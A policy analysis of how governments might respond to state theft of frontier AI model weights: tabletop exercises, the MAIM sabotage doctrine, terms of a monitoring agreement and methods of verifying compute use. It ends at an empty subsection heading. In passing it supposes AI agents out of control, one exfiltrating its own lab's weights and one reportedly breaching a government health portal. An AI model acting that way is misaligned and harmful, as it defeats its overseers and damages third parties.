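RAND has run such drills in its Infinite Potential series. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with players from government, research and industry, and described the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Each run lasts two hours and typically has 10 to 16 players, who act as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss options that their staffs have prepared, recommend a course of action, and then respond to new information in a second turn.

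The table compares two scenarios from that series with a related set of exercises in Europe. Several of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task.

| Exercise | Runs | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months | An American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support |
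| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An unknown attacker carries out a massive cyberattack | Investigators blame uncontrolled AI agents |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals exploit a government-backed model for cyberattacks | A competing model with equal abilities and few safeguards appears, with public weights |

None of these scenarios involves theft, but Two Moonshots raises the same choice between confronting China and making a deal with it. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who worried mainly about falling behind recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

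Predd and colleagues' summary doesn't specify how players wanted to counter China's progress. Their options could have ranged from tighter chip controls to sabotage, or included stealing the Chinese model, which would make the United States the thief. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, faster than the government's normal procedures allow. An administration that discovered a weight theft would probably divide along the same lines. It would do better to have that argument before a theft, since a stolen model may soon lose its lead.

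*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in the Robot Insurgency game wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. They learned who was responsible only in the second turn, set about a week later. An American president who had ordered an attack on Chinese data centres during that week would have attacked the wrong party. After a weight theft, the risk of this mistake would be greatest if one of the laboratory's own AI agents had sent the files out.

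Doubt about who the attacker was also kept players in other exercises from retaliating quickly. The Republic of Agora (2025), a website that reposts policy research, carried a report on these exercises, which simulated cyberattacks in Chinese and Russian scenarios. One player said they had to "sort of hurry up and wait", because they wanted to act forcefully but were still looking for the culprit.

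The European exercises are relevant to what happens if a stolen model spreads. RAND's European branch designed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and had 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet members. In the first turn, governments could put pressure on one developer. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that the second model removed that leverage. A stolen model would have the same effect if the thief, or someone who took it from the thief, published the weights.

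These exercises are better at finding gaps in a government's plans than at testing retaliation. RAND's designers write both turns in advance, so a reckless recommendation in the first turn cannot provoke a Chinese response in the second. The players also know that nobody will be hurt. An exercise about stolen weights would need a second team playing the Chinese leadership, free to decide whether to admit the theft, hide the copy or retaliate.

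### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a well-known proposal from March 2025, assumes that sabotage would mostly work, whereas the AI Futures Project assumed that it would mostly fail. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that states can sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals could disable the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They named this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought that it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

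Under the proposal, a state starts by spying on its rival's project. If it sees a bid for dominance, it can secretly interfere with the model's training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. To make the arrangement more stable, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and accept inspections to reassure the other side.

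Critics doubt that states could agree on what would justify an attack. The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out that AI has no clear red line comparable to a nuclear launch. Models improve gradually, so a government could always decide to wait another month. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics in September 2025 that a red line can deter without being exact. They suggested watching for when AI systems carry out AI research with little human help. Intelligence agencies could look for this, but laboratories are automating research in stages, so two governments could disagree about whether the same laboratory had reached that point.

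A rival may also fail to see what it is supposed to prevent. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies could miss a breakthrough in training methods that needed no new data centre, or misread a harmless project and prompt an attack on it. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the most advanced projects need enormous data centres and large staffs, which are hard to hide from satellites and spies. Their answer is fairly strong for training a new frontier model but much weaker for running a finished one.

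The objection about escalation is the hardest to answer. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM calls for action before the other side has attacked anyone. A leader who expects sabotage may therefore strike first, and damage to a data centre could start a wider conflict. MAIM's gradual steps are meant to reduce this danger. Its defenders can also argue that a government that feared permanent defeat would consider sabotage even without a doctrine for it. Both points are fair, but they leave open how the two sides would stop after the first attack.

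Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed an alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. After a weight theft, that approach would favour repairing software and protecting power grids and hospitals. Those measures make a stolen model less useful as a weapon, even if nobody can find the copy.

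### Threats during talks over a stolen copy

Sabotage works less well against a stolen model than against the projects MAIM was designed for. Training a frontier model occupies a very large data centre for months, so a well-timed attack can set the other state back a long way. A finished model runs on far fewer chips, and the thief can store spare copies anywhere. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips the thief needs, but the thief would still have the weights.

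The threat could also undermine the victim's request that the other government keep the copy on a few well-guarded machines, because doing so would give the victim a single target. A government that expected an attack would spread out its copies, hide them, and be reluctant to tell inspectors where the model was running.

A doctrine of mutual sabotage such as MAIM would also weaken the American complaint. MAIM starts with spying on the rival's project, because a state has to know what its rival is building in order to deter it. Beijing could say that it copied the model to learn whether the United States was close to dominance, and that having the copy made China less likely to attack American data centres. Washington would find it hard to accept mutual sabotage as a source of stability while treating the theft as an outrage. American companies also have much more computing power than Chinese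 ones, so they would have more to lose if both sides began to attack data centres.

Iran's nuclear programme offers some real-world evidence, though mixed, on how sabotage affects negotiation. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Iran replaced them and expanded the programme before it accepted limits in 2015, after years of economic sanctions. In April 2021, days after talks had begun in Vienna on restoring the 2015 agreement, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within a week began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level until then. It stayed in the talks, now in a stronger bargaining position, but they never restored the agreement.

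Stolen weights would be easier to replace than centrifuges, so sabotage would cause a shorter delay than it did in Iran. It might also provoke a response similar to Iran's. The government that stole the weights could connect the model to more military systems, or give it to more agencies, to show that the attack had failed.

A narrower threat might help. The victim could say privately that it would disrupt any large training project that used the stolen model to build a successor, or that it would respond with force if hackers used the copy to shut down a power grid. The victim has some chance of detecting either action. These threats also give the other government no reason to scatter a copy that it keeps within agreed limits, especially if the victim promises to leave the declared site alone. That promise matters only if the other government believes the victim could attack the site.

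The victim should be cautious about launching a cyberattack to prove that it can retaliate. The attack would need a legal justification that may not exist, and it would probably expose the secret access that lets the victim monitor the stolen model. If the attack also failed, as it does in *AI 2027*, the victim would lose both that access and the threat it hoped to use in the talks.

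## What would a monitoring agreement have to cover?

After a weight theft, a monitoring agreement would have to turn an envoy's first requests, such as guarding the stolen copy and not sharing it, into duties that both governments understand the same way. Negotiators would have little to build on. The September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly and colleagues noted, and the planned incident channel doesn't limit any model.

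*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears AI far beyond human ability would cause human extinction. The treaty would stop all large training runs, which goes much further than a dispute over one stolen model requires, but negotiators could borrow or adapt many of its clauses.

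### Why deletion cannot be the core

Requiring the stealing state to delete its copy would be a poor central duty, even though it is the most obvious demand, because no inspection can show that another copy doesn't exist. A spare copy would fit on a few hard drives. Chemical weapons are easier to eliminate, because replacing a destroyed stock of nerve agent takes chemicals and a factory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how states that join the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their stockpiles under the supervision of an international inspectorate, the OPCW. Even so, inspectors can only confirm the destruction of what a state has declared. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in 2013 and 2014, and investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

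Deleting the weights also doesn't remove what the state has already gained from them, including knowledge of the software flaws the model found and any models that engineers trained on its answers. And a government can't promise to delete a copy without admitting that it has one.

The main duties in a monitoring agreement should cover where the stolen model runs and what it does there. A copy that nobody runs does no harm, and running one at scale takes chips, electricity and staff, which are harder to hide than a file.

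Deletion could still help in a smaller role. Each deleted copy is one fewer for criminals to steal, and a company that had received the weights could no longer use them once it erased every copy. If both governments agreed that a site no longer held the model, any later sign of it there would be clear evidence of a breach. Deletion would be easiest to obtain once the model was out of date and the stealing state had little to lose. The agreement could require each side to erase any closed model from the other country that its agencies "may hold", so that neither side would have to admit having one.

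### Equal duties without an admission

Signing an agreement that binds only the stealing state amounts to a confession. China has consistently denied accusations of hacking, and it distrusts American proposals for limits even when they don't accuse it of anything. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally view" such proposals as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) observed that states in general are unlikely to limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same.

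The two governments could avoid an admission of theft by accepting the same duties for the most capable models on both sides. Each might declare the five most capable models that anyone runs on its territory, whoever developed them, without saying where they came from. If the stolen copy were among China's five, Beijing could list it as "Model 3" and let outsiders assume that it came from a secret Chinese project. The agreement could also state that it implies no finding about how either side obtained a model.

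The United States and China have used careful wording before to resolve a dispute without agreeing on who was to blame. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on the island without permission with its crew of 24. China demanded an apology. The American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance, but he did not accept blame for the collision. China presented the letter as an apology, although the United States said it wasn't one, and released the crew after 11 days.

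A text with equal terms for both countries would be easier to propose if unofficial experts from each had drafted it before any theft. Unofficial meetings served a similar purpose after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022. American officials used them to try out ideas for resuming the talks before taking those ideas into formal negotiations, according to Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the White House's National Security Council (KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026)).

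The victim state would give up a lot in return. It would get no public finding and no compensation, and would have to drop or postpone its demand for deletion. It would also have to limit its own laboratories, which did nothing wrong. American companies would have to declare models they keep for internal use, and American agencies could no longer copy Chinese weights. The thief would keep the model with or without an agreement, but critics could fairly object that an agreement also gives it some influence over the victim's industry. The victim could keep its right to prosecute individuals and to control chip exports.

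### Which models count

The agreement would have to define which models it covers, because the other duties depend on that definition. Naming the stolen model would be precise but would repeat the accusation of theft. To avoid this, the agreement could define models by ability, for example by covering any model that exceeds an agreed score on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. However, a state could test its own secret models leniently.

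Scher and colleagues instead use the amount of computation in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. FLOP are easier to define than ability, but the number needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. A fixed threshold would therefore allow stronger models every year.

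The definition also has to cover models derived from the original, since even a little further training produces different files. A fine-tuned model, meaning one adapted by further training, should count automatically. Distilled models are harder to deal with because comparing weights would not link them to the original, and covering them automatically would bring the whole dispute over Chinese distillation into the talks. A reasonable compromise is to count a distilled model only if it passes the ability test itself. This would leave out some useful models, but they would be the less dangerous ones.

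### Declaring copies and places

Each state would declare where its covered models run, because neither side can check limits on use without knowing where the models are. Training limits alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control inference too, which requires more invasive measures.

Their treaty gives states 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, with its location, the number of chips and serial numbers where available. States must update the register at least every 90 days. The 120-day deadline is too long for a stolen model that gives China a lead of six to eight months. Two weeks might be enough to register a short list of sites that run covered models.

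Secrecy is the main drafting problem, because a stolen copy would probably run in a military or intelligence facility. Scher and colleagues would allow different checks at sensitive sites, but warned that other states might consider this unfair. The register could at first identify such a site by a code and a region, then give its exact location once inspection rules were in place. A government that feared sabotage would also want a promise that declaring a site would not make it a target.

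### Security and transfer

Each state would protect its covered models to an agreed standard, such as SL4 on RAND's scale, since a second theft by criminals or a third country could hurt both. Holding both states to the same standard would embarrass the United States, the victim in this case, because OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3 and it might be in breach on the day it signed. The agreement would therefore need a timetable, perhaps with limits on staff access at once and SL4 within a year. It should also set requirements, such as a record of every access to the weights, without making either side reveal details of its defences that the other's hackers could use.

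The most urgent duty would probably be a ban on transferring the weights to other governments, companies or the public. Drafters would have to define "transfer". China's security services use contractors, so a rule that let "the government" hold a model might also let a private firm's staff copy it. Listing permitted sites instead of organisations would close that gap.

An agency could also keep the weights to itself and give a company millions of the model's answers to train on, so the ban should include answers supplied in bulk for training. The ban would have to exempt ordinary sales, since American companies routinely sell their models' answers.

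An equal ban on publication would affect China more, because its developers would have to stop publishing the weights of their best models once those models crossed the threshold. The two sides could avoid this by applying the bans on transfer and publication only to closed models that a state's own developers did not train. The bans would then restrict only a state that had such a model, and that state could sign without disclosing it.

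### Banned uses

The agreement would bar both states from using covered models to attack civilian infrastructure or to carry out AI research without human supervision. An attack on a power grid could kill people and start a war, and unsupervised research could produce a successor model that nobody understands. The agreement should not prohibit ordinary espionage, because neither state would give it up.

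The supervision rule could extend what the two countries' leaders have already agreed about human control of nuclear weapons and, according to Bessent, of other military decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told KPBS that years of quiet unofficial talks had made the nuclear agreement possible.

"Attack" and "supervision" would both need careful definitions. Hackers can spend years inside a water utility's network without damaging anything, as Volt Typhoon reportedly did, and their government could call this espionage rather than an attack. The rule would be clearer if it barred covered models from entering the control systems of listed services for any purpose. Someone who approves a thousand experiments with one click isn't supervising them, so the agreement might require a named person to approve each training run above a certain size.

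### Training successors

Limits on training would keep a state from using a stolen model to build one that outlasts it. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new models. They estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, the same chips would reach the limit in about ten weeks, and 16,000 chips would reach it in less than two hours. A state could still make small adaptations, but it would have to declare or hide any training above the limit.

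If the proposed limit for new models applied equally to all states, American laboratories could not train frontier models at all, since some developers were already exceeding it in 2025. That is a lot to give up to contain one stolen copy. A narrower rule would forbid each state to train on closed weights that its own developers did not produce, or on answers from a copy of those weights. The rule should specify answers from a copy, because covering all answers from foreign models would also ban Chinese companies from distilling Claude through customer accounts, and Beijing would probably treat that as a trade demand.

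### Incidents and further theft

Each state would warn the other if it lost control of a covered model, if someone stole a copy, or if one of its AI agents broke into the other country's systems. The planned incident channel could carry these warnings once the two governments agreed on who would answer them.

A government may hesitate to send a warning that could look like a confession. The agreement could encourage early warnings by barring the other side from using them as evidence of a breach. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. In disputes, Scher and colleagues would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But if an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, governments would need a first warning within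 hours. The warning might also have to reach other governments. VOA reported, for example, that Australia had blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal.

Unlike the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, a promise not to steal again should forbid taking a closed model's weights for any purpose and by any method, including paying an employee. That promise would conflict with the spying that monitoring relies on. Arms-control treaties usually protect national technical means, which are the satellites, intercepts and other intelligence a state itself uses to check compliance. Scher and colleagues include cyber operations in their definition. An agency allowed to enter a network to check whether a model is running could also copy the weights. The agreement could let a state observe where a model runs and what it does, but forbid copying it. This rule would be hard to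 enforce, but it would give the victim of another theft much clearer grounds for complaint than it has today.

### Duration and review

Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty of unlimited duration with a review conference every three years, and said that even three years might be too long. That is several times the useful life of a stolen model, so reviews every three months would better suit the duties that concern particular models. A model could leave the list once anyone can download another that does equally well on the agreed tests. The stealing state would want models removed sooner than the victim would, so they should choose the tests before they sign. The duties on security, incidents and further theft don't depend on any one model and could continue indefinitely.

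### Lessons from three older agreements

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 shows how rivals can regulate conduct without settling who was to blame. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft flew dangerously close. The agreement's main rules, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, bar ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on the other side's vessels and require surveillance ships to keep a safe distance. They also require each side to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, to report incidents through naval attachés and to attend an annual review. The agreement put no limit on either fleet and let each navy keep watching the other. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it used general rules of conduct instead of fixed distances.

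Smith wrote in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs ran them as practical talks, away from political attention. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The annual reviews continued after the Soviet Union dissolved and were still taking place in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to EUCOM's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit a covered model from entering a hospital's network without addressing how either state obtained the model.

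Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, the two sides exchanged data on their weapons and where they kept them. Inspectors visited the declared sites, sometimes at short notice, and constantly watched certain facilities. The treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads rather than trying to find and count every warhead, so every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten. Inspectors can't see copies of a model's weights, so an AI agreement could similarly count the servers that a state has set aside for covered models and assume that all of them run one. The number of chips is also more useful to know than the number of copies, because it limits how much work a model can do.

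An agreement should cover undeclared sites from the beginning, as the history of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards shows. For decades, IAEA inspectors concentrated on what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other locations, often with 24 hours' notice, and lets the host protect unrelated secrets. States can refuse to join the protocol, and Iran had not joined when an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002.

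Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But every member of a council, initially just the United States and China, would have to consent to each inspection, so the accused government could veto it. The agreement would be stronger if it guaranteed a fixed number of inspections that neither side could block. Inspecting both countries equally would go beyond what they accept in the nuclear field, where each chooses which of its civilian facilities to open to the IAEA.

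### Three versions of the agreement

The two governments could start with promises and add declarations and inspections later. Promises alone would be the quickest to agree on but the easiest to break. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The minimal version below has the same weakness. The middle version adds a confidential register and protects the victim against a successor built from its own weights. The full version would need rules for access to secret facilities and would slow the victim's laboratories.

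| Term | Minimal | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Each side's most capable closed models | Also their fine-tuned descendants | Also distilled models that pass the ability test |
| Copies and places | No declaration | Confidential list of sites | List of sites and chips, with inspections of undeclared sites |
| Security and transfer | Guard the weights; no transfer or publication of foreign closed models | Agreed security standard with a timetable | Same standard, open to inspection |
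| Uses | No attacks on civilian infrastructure | Also no entry into listed control systems | Also no unsupervised AI research |
| Successors | No limit | No training on foreign closed weights or on answers from copies | Also a limit on computation for both sides |
| Incidents and theft | Warnings; no further theft of weights | Also deadlines for answering questions | Also a joint technical staff |
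| Deletion | None | When a model leaves the list | At agreed sites, with witnesses |
| Review | Once a year | Every three months | Every three months |

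## How could compliance be checked?

Inspectors could check some terms of a monitoring agreement far better than others, mainly because some uses of a model need many more chips. Suppose the stolen model has 5 trillion weights, each stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. The file would be 2.5 terabytes and fit on a few drives. Running the model requires loading the weights into the fast memory of AI chips. Leading chips commonly have 288 gigabytes each, so nine of them would have just enough room for one copy.

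The table extends the calculation on the assumption that each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server and the cooling. The numbers of copies are upper limits, because a working system also needs memory to keep track of each task.

| Installation | Chips | Copies of the model | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 9 | 1 | 18 kilowatts |
| One rack | 72 | 8 | 144 kilowatts |
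| Ten racks | 720 | 80 | 1.4 megawatts |
| Large data centre | 100,000 | About 11,000 | 200 megawatts |

The file containing a model's weights is too small for anyone to monitor. Governments can realistically monitor large-scale use of a stolen model, because a site that draws 200 megawatts is very hard to hide, but they mostly can't monitor use on a few racks. This is a serious gap, because one copy can work on many tasks at once and a hacking unit might need only a few dozen copies.

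Researchers have proposed many ways to check how a state uses its chips. Each has gaps, so an agreement would have to combine several.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small or well-hidden sites, and what any site runs | In use |
| Chip registers | Missing chips and new purchases | Smuggled chips and old stock | Declarations could start within weeks |
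| Site inspection | Undeclared chips and equipment | What the chips did before the visit | Nuclear precedents exist |
| Network monitoring | Undeclared traffic at a known site | Work whose results stay inside | Designs only |
| Power sensors | Training disguised as ordinary use | Which model is running | Tests on single chips |
| Re-running declared work | False claims about that work | Work that nobody declared | Needs computers both sides trust |
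| Security features in chips | Which programs and models a chip runs | Older chips and hidden flaws | Some exist; new ones would take years |
| Proofs of erasure | Data left in a machine's memory | Copies elsewhere | Early tests |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Loyal or frightened staff | Ready |

### Finding the chips

Satellites can find large data centres without the other state's help. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s may cover only 2,000 square metres, and large cooling towers stand out beside a building that small. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of cooling units as hospitals and hotels, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with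 ordinary-looking air conditioning.

In the worked example, 10 megawatts would power about 5,000 of the newer chips, enough to run about 550 copies of the model. A state could therefore run a substantial hacking or research programme without exceeding the limit.

The 10-megawatt figure is based on one public study. In a sample of satellite images, the study's software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

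Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre draws a lot of power and its demand barely changes between day and night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. Including smaller data centres also adds many more sites to check. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A foreign government would need the local power company's cooperation to see the records, and the accused state could refuse.

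Chip registers track chips through sales and factories. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The two researchers expected further work to trace most of these but leave around a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking just for large facilities.

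New chips are easier to track, because three companies make nearly all the specialised memory they need and one company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A register would still have to cover China's own chip factories, so Beijing would have to admit foreign inspectors to an industry it is trying to protect.

Smuggling would weaken the register too. Lohn put past smuggling in the billions of dollars, and $1 billion worth of H100s could run about 1,000 copies of the example model. Each copy would need 32 chips, because an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the 2025 price of 16 H100s as about $500,000, so $1 billion would buy 32,000.

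Under the same draft treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The threshold works fairly well for the example model, since 16 H100s have about half the memory it needs, but a smaller model would fit below the threshold.

Inspectors on site can count chips, check serial numbers and trace the cables, but they can't see what the chips were doing the day before. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists environmental sampling among the tools of the IAEA, whose inspectors can find uranium particles on a wall long after the material has gone. A model leaves no comparable residue in a chip's memory once the power is off. With a day's notice, an operator could easily unload a model, but would find it much harder to remove hundreds of chips, their power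 supply and their cooling.

Secret facilities need different arrangements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommended that states keep AI computers away from advanced weapons, so that inspecting one doesn't expose the other. It also suggested research on data centres built into containers. Inspectors would examine a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the state could then move the container without disclosing where. An intelligence agency might accept this more readily than a visit to its headquarters.

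### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early method. Chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights they were training. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would collect hashes from a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check whether the record was true.

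Shavit's method would help enforce limits on training a successor, but a thief can use a finished model without training anything. Several later methods also focus mainly on training.

One way to check compliance is to put sensors on chips' power supplies. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned the electrical pattern of permitted work (running a model or sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of the training in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

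Kimpson also summarised two experiments from 2026 in which researchers taught software to recognise examples of training. The software was 97 per cent accurate in one experiment and 98 per cent in the other, but detection fell to between 43 and 88 per cent against certain disguises that were new to it. In one experiment, an extra test brought detection back to 98 per cent.

Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, about 30,000 times smaller than the example model. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If the operator secretly ran training during that recording, the monitor could later miss training without any sign of a fault. Even a perfect version wouldn't settle the main question, which is whether the stolen model is the one running. The experiment didn't test whether the sensor could tell one model from another, and two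 models of similar size doing similar work would probably look much the same.

Network monitoring gives better evidence of how a state uses a model, because the model's outputs usually have to leave the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state, while the operator keeps the data. The inspecting state can later choose hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where software checks it without showing it to the inspectors. Simple optical splitters let the operator confirm that the device sends the inspecting state only hashes.

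Random checks are likely to catch frequent cheating but miss rare cheating. If an operator has falsified one record in 1,000, then 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. If only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. A hacking operation could account for that small a share of a busy data centre's traffic.

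The device would also be better at keeping the weights in than at stopping their use. If the operator hid one kilobyte a second in permitted traffic, sending out the example model would take about 79 years, but sending commands to a hacked network would take only a few minutes. Cankaya and colleagues left other problems to separate measures. Guards or cameras would have to ensure that nobody installed a hidden transmitter, and the device can't reveal work whose results stay inside the building.

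Inspectors can check which model produced an answer by repeating the computation. The operator first hands over hashes of the model, the question and the answer, so that it can't change them later. The inspectors then pick a few answers at random, and a secure computer gives the declared model the same questions and compares the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes doing this on machines with no outside connection. The same system could check that an operator runs only approved models.

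Inspectors who rerun a model's work don't always get exactly the same answer, because chips can round numbers in slightly different ways. They have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator might use that tolerance to hide information in the model's answers. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an operator prove mathematically that an answer came from a declared model while keeping the model secret. These proofs are still too slow for routine use with frontier models.

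Re-running also covers only the work that an operator declares. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose combining it with power meters and similar sensors, which would show roughly how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would then check whether the declared work added up to that amount. This comparison would have to be very accurate to expose a small secret programme. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 1 per cent would leave 1,000 chips unexplained, enough for about 110 copies of the example model.

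Security features in the chips could provide more direct evidence. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without either seeing the other's. It can also certify which program ran. Harack and colleagues thought that existing features could be very useful, but that new ones would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

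Trust may be a bigger obstacle than time. China would have to trust reports from a chip designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust reports from one designed by Huawei. Inspectors can't examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore preferred separate monitoring devices outside the chips. These devices can be much simpler than the chips, and the two countries could make them together in a factory with older technology. Sealed enclosures that show signs of tampering could protect the servers and devices between visits, but Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers still had to design suitable ones.

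A proof of secure erasure could show that a particular machine no longer holds the stolen model, which could support the supervised deletion of a copy at an agreed site. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* explains that the inspecting side sends enough random numbers to fill the machine's entire memory, then asks for them back. The machine can return them only if it has stored them all, which leaves no room for anything else. The goal is to do this in minutes, but an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough space for 40 copies of the example model. Keeping storage drives out of the racks could reduce the unwiped space.

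### Asking the people involved

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can reveal sites that satellites and chip records have missed. Baker and colleagues included both among six largely independent verification methods, along with chip features, network taps, power sensors and national intelligence. If any three of the six each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time.

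A hidden site would defeat several of these methods at once, because inspectors can install taps and sensors only at places they know about. Verifiers would then have to rely on people who work at the site and on foreign spies. Baker and colleagues limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not cover a hacking unit with ten racks.

The more people a programme involves, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each of 50 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 39 per cent. With 500 people, it would be 99 per cent. But an intelligence agency would choose people who were much less likely to talk, and it could threaten their families. For these reasons, Harack and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes useful for open academic research but not for military or secret government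 projects.

Harack and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which a group of employees would regularly visit a neutral place and report whether the state was complying. In the most limited form, each employee would answer only yes or no, and the organisers would combine the answers before releasing them. This would protect individuals and reveal few secrets, but the state could hide a violation from everyone in the group. Interviews have the same weakness and may reveal more secrets, since an employee could accidentally disclose military information unrelated to the agreement.

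### Identifying a stolen model without exposing secrets

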